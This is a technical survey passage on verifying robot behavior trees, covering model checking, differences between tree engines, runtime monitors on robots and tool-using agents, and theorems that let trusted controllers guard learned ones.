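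Serbinowska and colleagues couldn't copy Ingrand's tree exactly, because the two tools use different node types. But an ordinary sequence in Ingrand's tool also returns to the child that was running, so a drone with his original tree would skip its battery checks in the same way. Serbinowska and colleagues also note that his tool can express their requirement and should find the same fault, given enough time and memory.

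A requirement can also be missing because people wrote requirements only for the parts of a system. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a simulated reconnaissance mission with four vehicles. Each vehicle had a monitor for its own rules, and all four reported compliance, but a monitor for the whole mission reported three violations. The vehicles had each collected one fragment of a prohibited intelligence package, they had jointly exceeded a limit on emissions, and one had entered a sensitive zone. These were runtime checks, but separate proofs about each vehicle would leave the same gap. The evaluation treats the mission monitor's own fault-free run as ground truth, so it can't show whether that monitor missed anything.

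### A drone that outflew its model

*Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for a drone in AirSim, a flight and driving simulator. The drone flew at a fixed height through a virtual neighborhood and had the obstacles' locations in advance. The team divided the neighborhood into a grid and verified that the controller navigated correctly, assuming the drone moves at most one tile per step.

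Keeping that assumption true is easy but requires always flying slowly. When the team flew the drone faster, it violated both safety and liveness, though they don't report how often.

The safety violation can occur because the controller looks only one tile ahead. It can choose a direction in which the next tile is free but the one after it holds an obstacle. At one tile per step, the drone would stop before the obstacle and choose again, but at two tiles per step it hits the obstacle. The liveness violation is a loop. In one of the team's examples, the controller sends the drone down two tiles and then up two tiles, back to where it started. At that speed the drone would alternate between the two positions forever, whereas moving up a single tile would get it out of the loop.

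The fast drone made moves that the model didn't include, so the proof didn't cover them. The team later added monitors that shorten the next move to one tile when there is a danger of a collision or a loop, and verified that the new combination was safe.

The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* calls the difference between a model and the world the "reality gap".

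### The same tree on a different engine

A tree needs an engine, the library that sends the ticks and passes the statuses back. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2024) points out that behavior trees have no agreed formal semantics. A tree can therefore behave differently even in different versions of the same library.

The clearest example is the sequence node in BehaviorTree.CPP, whose behavior changed between versions while its name, SequenceNode, stayed the same. ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, hosts documentation for both an early version and version 3. In the early version, the node ticks earlier children again if a later one is running. In version 3, it does not. Version 4 keeps the new behavior, according to *sequence_node.h File Reference* (Faconti, 2025). Anyone who wanted the old behavior had to use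 a different node, the reactive sequence.

PyTrees has also changed. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (Colledanchise and Natale, 2021) compared six libraries and found that PyTrees had only a sequence with memory. Version 2.2 introduced a choice between sequences with and without memory, according to py_trees' *Releases* page. Nav2 adds its own sequence, which ticks all the earlier children again and moves on to the next child even if one of them is still running.

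| Library | Node | Earlier children while a later one is running |
|---|---|---|
| BehaviorTree.CPP, early version | SequenceNode | ticks them again |
| BehaviorTree.CPP, versions 3 and 4 | SequenceNode | skips them |
| BehaviorTree.CPP, versions 3 and 4 | ReactiveSequence | ticks them again |
| PyTrees in 2021 | Sequence | skips them |
| PyTrees from version 2.2 | Sequence | depends on a setting |
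| Nav2 | PipelineSequence | ticks them again, without stopping at a running child |

In BehaviorTree.CPP, the plain Sequence node is what textbooks call a sequence with memory. The library's SequenceWithMemory is a different node, and Ghiorzi and colleagues list no textbook equivalent for it.

In the file-cleaning tree, the difference determines whether BackupExists runs again before a delayed deletion. An engineer could prove "delete only if a backup exists" for a sequence that repeats its checks, then lose that guarantee by running the same tree on an engine whose sequence skips them. The battery fault comes from the same kind of memory, and a reactive sequence there would have measured the battery again.

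Libraries also differ in how actions run between ticks. Colledanchise and Natale describe synchronous and asynchronous designs. In a synchronous design, an action does a small piece of work at each tick and then waits for the next one, so a robot that receives fewer ticks per second works more slowly. In an asynchronous design, the action keeps running between ticks, and each tick only checks its status. Only two of the six libraries supported asynchronous actions, which surprised Colledanchise and Natale because they consider such actions fundamental in robotics. *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020) reports that implementations also differ in concurrency, with some alternating between activities and others running them at the same time.

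BehaVerify runs the children of a parallel node in turn, so a proof with it wouldn't cover failures that occur only when the children run simultaneously. Suppose two children each check whether the gripper is free and then reserve it. If they run one after the other, the second finds the gripper taken. If they run simultaneously, both checks can succeed before either child reserves it.

None of these papers traces an accident to a mismatch between engines, but anyone who applies a proof has to know which rules the robot's engine follows. Ingrand avoids the problem by running the verified model directly.

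### Changes in the middle of a tick

BehaVerify's proofs don't cover a backup disappearing after the guard checks for it but before the deletion in the same tick. The risk of such a change grows with the length of the tick.

The tree itself can also cause problems within a single tick by starting one action before halting another. Suppose a robot has a reactive selector with two children. The first, ReturnToDock, fails as long as the battery is good, and the second, FetchBox, is driving the robot to a shelf. When the battery runs low, ReturnToDock starts driving and returns running, and only then does the selector halt FetchBox. For a short time, both actions send commands to the same wheels. Ghiorzi and colleagues describe this overlap as an open problem with reactive nodes. The programmer of each action could guard against it, but Ghiorzi and colleagues would prefer a safeguard in the rules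 of the tree, since unintended effects are likely in large systems. The BehaviorTree.CPP documentation (Colledanchise and Faconti, 2023) warns that a reactive sequence must have at most one asynchronous child "to work properly".

A model with one step per tick can easily miss the overlap, because FetchBox is active before the tick, ReturnToDock is active after it, and the requirement "never two driving actions at once" holds in both states. BehaVerify lets a requirement refer to values in the middle of a tick, but that helps only if the engineer's description of the leaves includes when each action starts and stops.

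Halting an action also takes time. Ghiorzi and colleagues assume that a node can halt within the tick period, and the tree waits until it has. Colledanchise and Natale give the example of a two-legged robot, which has to put both feet on the ground before it stops walking. The tree tests no conditions while it waits. The assumption that nodes return instantly is plainly false for such a robot, although the error may be too small to matter if the robot stops quickly and ticks are far apart. As with the engines, these are known design hazards, not reported accidents.

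### Searches that don't finish

When a model checker times out, the requirement remains undecided. It may be true, or there may be a violation in the part of the search that the checker never reached.

How often verification times out depends heavily on the time allowed. For example, BT2Fiacre timed out after five minutes on the survey drone's height limit, which Ingrand had proved with more time and a larger machine. Serbinowska and colleagues also report that BT2BIP timed out on linear-time requirements for larger trees that BehaVerify could handle. This comparison is weaker because they couldn't get the released version of BT2BIP to run.

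Liveness is often the first property that takes too long to verify. For the drone with monitors, Serbinowska and colleagues could verify safety on a range of grids. Verifying that the drone always reaches its destination took about 25 minutes on their easiest case, a 9 by 9 grid with few obstacles, and they didn't complete the check on any other grid. They argue that the result still gives some evidence for the other grids, since all of them use the same liveness monitor. That is reasonable, but the evidence is limited because the loops depend on where the obstacles are, which differs between grids.

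Engineers also can't easily predict whether a check will finish. According to Ingrand, some very large trees have few reachable states, while a simple tree with much parallelism and many loops can be intractable. Several trees running side by side would probably be intractable too, because the model checker has to consider every order in which their steps can occur. After a timeout, an engineer can simplify the model and try again, but each simplification adds an assumption about the robot. With Ingrand's method, simplifying the model also means that the robot no longer runs the same model that the model checker examined.

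### Evidence from robots in use

The best field evidence comes from behavior trees that nobody had formally verified. *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees* (Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues, 2023) studied the trees of Magazino, a German company whose robots pick items from warehouse shelves. Two of the five researchers worked for the company.

The researchers looked for one type of bug, in which a leaf needs data that no earlier leaf has produced. For instance, one leaf may estimate an object's position, and a leaf in a distant part of the tree may use that estimate. If an unusual failure makes the tree skip the first leaf, the second has no input. The diagram of the tree doesn't show this dependency. The researchers' program checks each dependency separately. It removes the parts of the tree that can't affect the dependency, then searches for a run that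 reaches the second leaf without the data. On randomly generated trees with up to about 3,500 nodes, this nearly always took less than a second.

Köckemann and colleagues report that such bugs often reach deployed robots and can remain unnoticed for days or weeks, because they tend to be in branches that run only after something exceptional has gone wrong. When one occurs, the robot has to stop executing its tree. They give no count of these incidents. In the trees they tested, they found only minor problems that would have little effect on the robots' work. They had expected this, since several hundred robots were already using those trees every day and any serious bugs had presumably been found.

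A check can also raise a false alarm. In one of their examples, the checking program found a run with missing data in a fragment of a real tree. The full tree doesn't have this problem because a part outside the fragment supplies the data. The fragment relied on that but didn't state it as an assumption.

This evidence doesn't show how often verified trees fail, or how they compare with unverified ones. Magazino's trees had been validated by daily use, not by proof. Serbinowska and colleagues have run verified trees on underwater vehicles and quadcopters, but their account of the tool includes no figures on how those robots performed over time. Verification plausibly makes robots fail less often in the field, but the published work on behavior trees hasn't tested this.

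### What counterexamples and stated assumptions are good for

Defenders of verification can argue that these cases partly support it. A model checker found the battery fault after test runs with random faults had missed it. It also produced a counterexample, which BehaVerify can draw as one picture of the tree per tick. The picture of the failing tick shows a critical battery, an active flight to the charger and a landing action that never ran, so an engineer can see where to look for the fault.

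Stating an assumption similarly helps to diagnose failures. The AirSim team had written down that the drone moves at most one tile per step, so when fast flight went wrong, that assumption was an obvious possible cause. They could then change the tree and verify it again without the old speed limit.

A robot can also check stated assumptions while it works. The 2018 survey describes a method by Ferrando and colleagues that recognizes unexpected behavior in the environment, which shows when an earlier verification no longer applies. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024), the robot's specification lists things the environment is supposed never to do, and a compiler turns this list into a monitor. At each step, the monitor tests every assumption against the previous readings of the environment, the robot's own state and the new readings.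 It returns the assumptions that failed so that the robot can respond to them. For the fast drone, the assumption would be that the old and new positions are at most one tile apart, and the first longer move would violate it.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes an assumption, rather than relying on someone to think of it, for systems in which a neural network interprets sensor data. The method first checks that the rest of the system meets its requirement if the network makes no mistakes. It then calculates the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the requirement still holds, meaning one that rules out no more than necessary. During operation, a monitor compares the actual outputs with this assumption. The calculation relies on a model of the rest of the system, so an error in that model would carry over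 into the assumption.

Neither kind of monitor would have saved the survey drone. Its battery ran down, which was not unexpected, and the tree had stopped taking the readings that would have revealed the danger.

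## How runtime monitors check a running tree

A runtime monitor checks a single run while it happens. It needs a requirement and a stream of events, such as battery readings or commands to the wheels, but no model of the robot, so it still works when the robot does something that engineers didn't model. However, its result applies only to that run, and it often reports a violation only after the harm is done.

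### From a formula to a monitor

BehaVerify can generate monitors from formulas in linear temporal logic. It uses the program LTL2BA to translate each formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads an infinite run step by step and may have several possible transitions at each step. The automaton accepts the run if some choice of transitions takes it through accepting states infinitely often.

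A monitor has only the beginning of a run, so it keeps the set of states the automaton could be in after the events so far and updates this set at every step. If the set becomes empty, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is "violated". If the set contains an accepting state in which the automaton can stay whatever happens next, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise, the verdict is "undecided".

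For the file-cleaning tree, take the requirement (not delete) U backup, which prohibits deletion until a backup exists. Its automaton has two states, Waiting and BackedUp. From Waiting, the automaton can stay where it is if the tick contains no deletion, and it can move to BackedUp if a backup exists. BackedUp is accepting, and the automaton can stay there forever. The table shows three possible first ticks, all starting from Waiting:

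| Events in the tick | Possible states afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| no backup, no deletion | Waiting | undecided |
| backup, no deletion | Waiting, BackedUp | satisfied |
| no backup, deletion | none | violated |

With a backup and no deletion, the automaton could also have stayed in Waiting, but one way of accepting the run is enough.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a more thorough construction. It tracks the formula and its negation side by side and gives a verdict as soon as every possible continuation would lead to the same one. BehaVerify's simpler test never gives a wrong verdict, but it may go longer without reaching one. With the more thorough construction, the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and the finished monitor can grow exponentially with the automaton, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent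 Systems* (2025). BehaVerify's monitor computes only the set it currently needs, so it doesn't have to list all possible sets in advance.

Once a monitor reaches a definite verdict, nothing that happens later can change it. After one violation, it would keep reporting that violation forever, which is useless on a robot that has to keep working. BehaVerify lets the program reset the monitor after a violation so that it can detect the next one.

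### What a finite run can decide

The automaton for F done ("the file is eventually archived or deleted") also has a waiting state, but this automaton can always stay in it. The set of possible states therefore never becomes empty, so the monitor can never report a violation, though it can report success as soon as the file is archived or deleted. For G (delete → backup), the monitor can report a violation but never success, because one deletion without a backup empties the set, while no finite run can show that the requirement will hold forever.

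For some formulas, a monitor can never reach a verdict. Suppose a robot must eventually start charging whenever its battery is low. The monitor can't report a violation, because the robot may still start charging in the next tick. It can't report that the requirement is satisfied either, because the battery may run low again later and the robot may then never charge. Bollig calls a finite run "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a definite verdict, and for this requirement every finite run is ugly.

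A monitor can detect that a required event is late if the requirement sets a deadline. For "charging starts within ten ticks of a low reading", the monitor sets a counter to ten when the reading arrives and subtracts one at each tick. If the counter reaches zero before charging starts, the monitor reports a violation.

| Requirement | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can it report satisfaction? |
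|---|---|---|
| never delete without a backup | yes | no |
| no deletion until a backup exists | yes | yes |
| the file is eventually archived or deleted | no | yes |
| the file is archived or deleted within ten ticks | yes | yes |
| every low battery eventually leads to charging | no | no |
| every low battery leads to charging within ten ticks | yes | no |

Bollig counts a formula as monitorable if every finite run has some continuation that leads to a verdict. By this definition, "eventually archived or deleted" is monitorable, although its monitor can never raise an alarm. An engineer who wants alarms therefore has to check separately whether a finite run can violate the requirement.

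The engineer also has to choose the deadline. If it is too short, the monitor raises an alarm about a robot that was about to charge, and if it is too long, the alarm may come when the battery is nearly empty.

A monitor can sometimes give an earlier verdict if it has a model of the system. In one of Bollig's examples, a system repeats one signal until it either recovers or has an error, after which no further errors can occur. A monitor with this model can report "no error will ever happen" as soon as it receives the recovery signal. Without the model, it would stay undecided forever. However, the verdict may be wrong if the model is inaccurate. NuRV, an extension of the model checker nuXmv, builds such monitors, but they can be very large. When Serbinowska and colleagues tried it in 2024 with deliberately simplified models, the smallest file it generated was 26 megabytes, while the largest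 monitor from BehaVerify was 582 kilobytes.

### Monitors on a service robot

Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*, built monitors for a service robot that has to drive to a given place. If its battery falls below 30 percent, it has to drive to a charging station, wait until the battery is full, and then resume its journey.

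The robot's software has three layers. Each leaf of the tree calls a skill, which is a small state machine. The skill in turn sends requests to components, such as the battery reader or the navigation program, and works out which status the leaf returns. The monitors receive copies of the messages between these layers without interfering with them. The team checked two rules:

- The battery reading must never be below 20 percent. The team assumed that a tenth of the battery is enough to reach the charging station from anywhere, so a robot that turns back at 30 percent should arrive with at least 20.
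- If the reading is 30 percent or less while the robot is driving to its destination, a command to drive to the charging station must follow within a set number of ticks.

The monitor for the 20 percent rule waits for a battery reading, compares it with 20, and either waits for the next one or enters an error state. The monitor for the 30 percent rule first waits for a message that the robot is on its way, then for a low reading. It then starts a countdown that drops by one at each tick of the tree. A command to drive to the charging station resets the monitor. If the countdown reaches zero first, the monitor enters an error state.

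In the first of three experiments, the team manually changed a simulated robot's battery level to 10 percent, and the monitor for the 20 percent rule entered its error state. In the second, also in simulation, they put a bug into the skill that checks the battery, so it returned success whenever the level was above 20 percent instead of 30. The robot drove on with a low battery, and the monitor for the 30 percent rule reported an error. The third experiment used a real humanoid robot, R1. When its battery was low, it set off for the charging station, but a person with a joypad kept steering it away. The battery fell to 19 percent, and the monitor reported a violation of the 20 percent rule.

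In all three cases the monitor reported the violation but did not prevent it. Serbinowska and colleagues point out that the tree cannot react to these monitors. In the joypad experiment, a reaction might have helped little anyway, because the robot was already attempting the correct action. The team deliberately introduced one fault in each experiment, so the experiments show that the monitors work on a robot but not how many faults they would catch in daily use.

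The faulty skill is the most useful of the three for anyone who doesn't trust a leaf. The monitor received the battery reading as it passed from the battery reader to the skill, so the skill's error couldn't affect that reading. If the monitor had received only the status that the leaf returned, it couldn't have detected the low battery.

But this design still depends on the tree for its battery readings. The battery reader sends a reading only when the skill requests one, and the skill does that only when the tree ticks the skill's leaf. If the tree skipped its battery check, as the survey drone's tree did on its way to the charger, no readings would arrive and neither monitor would report anything. A monitor for the survey drone would have needed its own battery readings, or an extra rule that a reading must arrive every few ticks.

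### Monitors that the tree can use

The contingency monitors that Serbinowska and colleagues presented in 2024 are part of the tree. The engineer writes a formula, chooses where in the tree the monitor runs, and specifies how the tree reacts to each verdict. Of the four verification tools in their 2026 comparison, only BehaVerify and BT2Fiacre support runtime monitors.

Their example is the drone that had collided and looped in their models once it flew faster than one tile per step. The new version moves two tiles per step by default. At each step the controller chooses a direction, and two monitors check it before the drone moves. One reports a violation if moving two tiles in that direction would end on an obstacle. The other reports a violation if the direction is the opposite of the previous one. If either reports a violation, the drone moves only one tile. The monitors can prevent harm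 because they check each move beforehand. A monitor that received only the drone's position would report a collision after it had happened.

The monitor against reversals is meant to ensure that the drone reaches its destination, which is a liveness property. No monitor can detect that the drone will never arrive, so the team chose a safety property that rules out one cause, flying back and forth between two places. This only partly substitutes for the liveness property, because a drone that circled through four positions would never reverse direction, and the monitor would never report anything. Serbinowska and colleagues don't claim that these two monitors would fix any other tree.

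A substitute like this needs a proof that it works, and the contingency design allows one. BehaVerify translates the monitors back into its own input language, and nuXmv then checks the tree, the monitors and the tree's reactions as a single system. With both monitors, the drone never hits an obstacle. When the team removed the collision monitor, nuXmv found a run that ends in a crash. When they removed the other monitor instead, it found a run in which the drone shuttles between two points forever. On one small grid, they also proved that the drone always reaches its destination.

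### Delays and errors in the monitor itself

Serbinowska and colleagues compared their monitors with Copilot's. Copilot is a language for writing runtime monitors, and its project page lists drone test flights at NASA's Langley Research Center among its uses. An engineer writes a Copilot monitor as a computation on streams of values, and Copilot turns it into a C program that needs a fixed amount of memory.

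To time the monitors, the team simulated the two-tile drone on grids from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 cells, with 10,000 runs of 1,000 moves each, and subtracted the time the same program took without them. The two tools were about equally fast, and Copilot's files were smaller. Both tools' collision monitors worked as intended, but Copilot's reversal monitor reported each violation one step late, which Copilot's tutorial describes as normal behavior.

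The reversal monitor is supposed to shorten the move that would take the drone back to where it came from. If the warning arrives a step late, the drone has already made that move at full length. Engineers can combine monitors from different tools, because the generated Python program accepts monitors from elsewhere. The team confirmed that Copilot's collision monitor and BehaVerify's reversal monitor work together.

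A monitor can also contain ordinary programming errors. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, distinguish two ways a monitor can be wrong. Its description may not express the rule the engineer intended, or the compiled program may not match the description. They built CopilotVerifier to rule out the second error. For each monitor, it proves that the C program calls the same alarm functions with the same values as the Copilot description specifies, for all inputs.

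Tests on Copilot's own examples found several bugs in Copilot, a tool made for safety-critical systems. These included wrong C code and unsafe use of memory. In one case, the generated program computed the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. Copilot's developers have fixed all of these bugs. BehaVerify's proofs about monitors leave a similar gap, because nuXmv checks a version of the monitor in BehaVerify's language, while the robot runs a separately generated version in Python or C.

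### Running the verified model

Ingrand closes much of this gap by running the verified Fiacre model itself on an engine called Hippo. Only the leaves differ between verification and execution. The model checker explores every status a leaf could return. On the robot, a condition calls a C or C++ function and returns its result, while an action starts a function in a separate thread and returns "running" until that function finishes.

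Every run on the robot is therefore also a run of the model, so a proof about all runs of the model applies to the robot. This holds whatever the functions in the leaves compute, but requirements with time limits depend on how long those functions take. In Ingrand's experiments, one unit of model time was a tenth of a second, and he expects condition functions to return quickly. A condition that waited half a second for an answer would break that assumption.

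An engineer can add a monitor to the model as one more process. In Ingrand's video game example, a small Fiacre program detects triple clicks of a mouse, and a monitor checks for players who use a device to click for them. The monitor waits 50 milliseconds after the first click. If the program detects a complete triple click within that time, the monitor reports cheating, because no person clicks that fast. The monitor uses the same language and clock as the program, so no separate tool has to translate the program's events.

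Ingrand calls the overhead of running the survey drone's tree this way negligible, but gives no measurements. He also suggests using Hippo for trees too complex for the model checker. The engineer then has no proof, but can still run the complete model with monitors added.

### Rejecting and cancelling robot actions

In ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, an action is an operation that takes some time, such as driving to a place or moving an arm. A leaf of a behavior tree can start an action by sending a goal to the program that carries it out. That program accepts or rejects the goal, sends progress reports while it works, and returns a result when it finishes. The leaf can also send a request to cancel the goal.

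*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends an existing monitoring tool to handle this whole exchange. ROS 2 spreads each action over five communication channels, so the monitor uses the goal's ID to match related messages. It intercepts each message, sends a description of it to a separate program that checks the requirement, and waits for the verdict before passing the message on.

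A monitor's options depend on when it detects a violation. If the goal itself violates the requirement, the monitor can reject it before anything moves. It has to send the rejection back to the sender, which would otherwise wait forever for an answer. Once the receiving program has accepted the goal, the monitor has to request a cancellation, and the robot may already be moving. Blocking a progress report does not by itself stop the robot.

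Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried this on a simulated robot with wheels, an arm and a gripper. Separate programs control the driving and the arm, and neither has complete information about the other's actions. Three rules connect them: the robot may start driving only if its arm is in one of two compact positions, and while driving, it must reject new arm movements and new requests to open the gripper. In one test, the robot was carrying a box to a destination five meters away, and after two meters a test program sent a request to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor it rejected the request and kept driving with the box. A second test, which requested an arm movement instead, went the same way. The two tests show that the mechanism works, but Paltrinieri and Ferrando don't present them as an exhaustive test of the rules.

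The monitor slows the robot's communication. In a benchmark with 400 very short actions, it raised the total time from 0.9 to 8.8 seconds, adding about 20 milliseconds per action. The benchmark's checking program approved every message without testing a rule, so checking a real requirement would take longer. An extra 20 milliseconds hardly matters for a robot that drives for a minute, or for a leaf that waits half a second for a language model. The benchmark ran one action at a time, but simultaneous actions might delay one another because all messages wait for the same checking program.

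A monitor of this kind runs outside the tree, but its rejections affect what the tree does. When the monitor rejects a leaf's goal, the leaf will normally return failure, so in the file-cleaning tree a rejected deletion would lead to another call of MakeBackup. An earlier proof about the tree covers this case only if the model used in the proof allowed the leaf to fail at that point. Ingrand's models always allow this, but in BehaVerify it depends on how the engineer described the leaf.

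### What carries over to other leaves

None of these monitors depends on how a leaf makes its choice. To check "delete only if a backup exists", a monitor needs two facts at each tick: whether the leaf is deleting the file and whether a backup exists. It works the same way whether a fixed rule or a language model chose the deletion, even if the provider replaced that model overnight. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies temporal monitors to language-model agents and checks rules of a similar form, such as the rule that an irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that object.

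The monitor must not get its facts from the leaf it is checking. If ChooseAction itself reported that a backup exists, a mistake by the language model would mislead the monitor too. In one example from *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a language model proposes actions and can attach a note to each, but the monitor never receives the notes.

Some effects produce no event. Suppose ChooseAction archives the file and the archiving program overwrites an older file with the same name. A monitor that receives only the word "archive" can't detect this, whatever logic it uses. Bollig proves this for a simple system in which an error changes nothing that an observer receives afterwards. In another of his examples, the error always becomes visible eventually, but there is no limit on how long that takes. Paltrinieri and Ferrando describe a similar problem with their own rules. After a robot has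 finished grasping a fixed handle, no arm action is running, but the robot may still be holding the handle when it starts to drive.

Detection may also come too late. Cancelling an action can stop a robot that is driving in the wrong direction, but it can't restore a deleted file. To prevent a deletion, the monitor has to intercept the request and hold it until there is a verdict. This works for rules that can be checked using the current request and the history, but not for an action that is harmless at the start and causes a violation later, because the monitor would have to predict the violation. Paltrinieri and Ferrando leave such predictions to future work.

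Some requirements depend on events that ordinary code can't detect. "Never delete a file that somebody still needs" is a simple safety property that would need only a tiny monitor, but no ordinary program can test whether somebody still needs the file. Another language model could make that judgment, but the monitor's verdict would then be only as reliable as that model. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes monitors with four possible verdicts instead of three, so that a component's guess can't produce a definite refusal. The engineer still has to decide whether the agent may delete the file when the verdict isn't definite.

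## Guards and fallbacks around an unreliable learned controller

A monitor can report that a leaf is about to break a rule, but something else then has to take over. Control theorists have worked out when a behavior tree can itself switch to a trusted controller before an untrusted one causes harm. Their proofs hold for almost anything the untrusted controller does, so they are attractive for leaves that contain neural networks. But they assume that the system can't move far between two checks, which suits robots much better than software that sends messages or deletes files.

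### Regions of the state space

In the theory, a robot's situation is a point in a state space, whose coordinates might be position, speed and battery level. Every node divides this space into three non-overlapping regions, success (S), failure (F) and running (R), according to the status it would return at each point. A condition has an empty running region.

The regions of a sequence or selector follow from those of its children. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, give the formulas for two children, where ∩ means "in both regions" and ∪ means "in at least one of them":

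| Region of the parent | Sequence | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| success | S₁ ∩ S₂ | S₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ S₂) |
| failure | F₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ F₂) | F₁ ∩ F₂ |
| running | R₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ R₂) | R₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ R₂) |

The first child's regions also determine which child controls the robot. The second child has control inside S₁ in a sequence and inside F₁ in a selector, and the first child has control everywhere else. Either child can be a tree, so the same rules work for trees of any size. The rules assume that a node's status depends only on the current state, which isn't true of nodes with memory unless the engineer counts that memory as part of the state.

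### Keeping a safe distance

*How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2014) used these regions to prove that one child of a sequence can protect the robot from the other. In their example, the first child keeps a drone above 1,000 feet and the second carries out its mission. Engineers can then change the mission software without touching the part that prevents crashes.

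The theorem concerns an unsafe region O, such as the states in which the drone has hit the ground. The first child has to be "safeguarding", which means three things:

- If it starts anywhere in a certain region I, it never enters O.
- From I, it reaches its success region S₁ within a fixed time.
- I contains every reachable state within a distance d of S₁.

The second child can be any tree that moves the state by less than d in each time step. A sequence of the two, started in I, then never enters O. This holds because the second child acts only inside S₁ and its steps are shorter than d, so if the state leaves S₁, it lands in I. The first child takes over at the next tick, and from I it never enters O.

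In their 2017 book, Colledanchise and Ögren apply this to a robot that must not run out of power and never goes more than 100 units from its charging station. When the battery falls to 20 percent, the first child drives the robot back at one unit per step, using 0.1 percentage points per step, so the longest return uses 10 points. If the second child always uses less than 5 points in a step, more than 15 percent is left when the first child takes over, and the robot arrives with more than 5. If a single step could use 15 points, the robot might not get back. The fast drone in AirSim failed for a similar reason, because its steps were too long.

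### Reaching the goal in finite time

A robot that never leaves its charging station is safe but useless, so Colledanchise and Ögren also studied when a tree reaches its goal. They call a tree finite-time successful if it has a region of attraction, meaning a set of states from which it always reaches its success region within a fixed time without leaving the region of attraction on the way.

For a selector, the second child must finish in a state from which the first can succeed. Formally, S₂ must lie inside the first child's region of attraction. In the 2017 version, that region must also cover the first child's whole running region. If both children are also finite-time successful, the selector succeeds within the sum of their time limits.

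The book's example is a humanoid robot that has to walk home. Its selector first tries walking, which fails unless the robot is standing. It then tries standing up from sitting, and finally sitting up from lying down. Each later child prepares the robot for the one before it. Colledanchise and Ögren give time limits of 10, 4 and 10 seconds, or 24 in total. But by their own figures, the robot walks at most half a meter at 0.1 meters per second, which takes 5 seconds, so a total of 19 seconds would be enough.

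The condition for a sequence is stricter, because S₁ must consist exactly of the second child's region of attraction and success region. Suppose the first child opens a door and the second drives through it. The second child must not bump the door shut, because the robot would then have to open it again and the time limit would no longer hold. In the worst case, each child keeps moving the robot into the other's region, and control switches back and forth at every step.

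Colledanchise and Ögren call their assumption that every action succeeds in finite time "fairly strong", since their humanoid's grasping was somewhat unreliable. The assumption is even harder to meet with learned controllers. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that moves to an item, grasps it, moves to the goal and places the item there. If its learned "place" controller drops the item too early, the robot has to go back and grasp it again.

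Rietz and colleagues use a more general theorem, which covers all behavior trees that switch on the current state. The engineer numbers the leaves in their intended order. If each controller leaves its own region within a fixed time, and always enters the region of a later leaf or the overall success region, the tree succeeds in finite time. To make learned controllers respect this order, Rietz and colleagues train estimators to predict which actions would undo earlier progress, and block those actions. Their method outperformed earlier ones in simulation. But the estimators are learned too, so the theorem's condition holds only as far as their predictions are right.

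### A learned controller between two trusted ones

Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, avoid having to trust anything learned. They combine three controllers. The safety controller keeps the system out of danger. The learned controller is efficient but comes without guarantees. The model-based controller, which engineers derive from the equations of motion, is less efficient but provably reaches the goal. In a revised version of the paper, the tree looks like this:

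```
Sequence
├── SafetyController
├── Selector
│   ├── CostTooHigh    (condition)
│   └── LearnedController
└── ModelBasedController
```

The cost accumulates while the tree runs, and it can simply be the time elapsed. Let C be the region in which the cost is too high and G the goal region. The learned and model-based controllers both return success in G and running everywhere else. The rules for regions then determine which controller acts:

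| State | Controller in charge |
|---|---|
| outside S₁ | safety controller |
| inside S₁, but in neither C nor G | learned controller |
| inside S₁, and in C or G | model-based controller |

Outside S₁, the safety controller hasn't succeeded, so the sequence stops there. Inside S₁, the sequence moves on to the selector. While the cost is acceptable, CostTooHigh fails and the selector ticks the learned controller, which returns running until it reaches the goal. Once the cost is too high, CostTooHigh succeeds, so the selector succeeds and the sequence moves on to the model-based controller. The sequence also moves on to the model-based controller if the learned controller reaches the goal, since the model-based controller is better at staying there.

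The main theorem in the revised version by Sprague and Ögren has four conditions:

1. From every state outside O, the safety controller reaches S₁ within a time τ₁ and never enters O. S₁ lies within the states outside O and doesn't fill them completely.
2. From every state in a region B, the model-based controller reaches G within a time τ₅ without leaving B.
3. If the system hasn't reached the goal by some time T, the cost is too high from then on.
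4. S₁ consists exactly of G and B.

The tree then reaches the goal within T + τ₁ + τ₅ from any starting state outside O, and it never enters O. None of the conditions concerns the learned controller's training or error rate.

The time limit allows at most T for the learned controller. The system may leave S₁ many times during that period, and the safety controller brings it back each time. The system may also be outside S₁ at time T, so the safety controller needs up to τ₁ to return it. The model-based controller then needs at most τ₅. This limit holds only if the time the safety controller spends on rescues before T also counts toward T. If the count restarted after each rescue, the learned controller could keep causing emergencies, and the tree might never reach the goal.

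The fourth condition ensures that the model-based controller starts where it works and that the safety controller never interrupts it. Sprague and Ögren concede that such an exact match is hard to achieve and check. Their second theorem therefore gives the safety controller two success regions, a small one inside G ∪ B and a large one around it. When the system leaves the large region, the safety controller takes over until the system reaches the small one. A thermostat similarly uses two temperatures to avoid constantly switching on and off.

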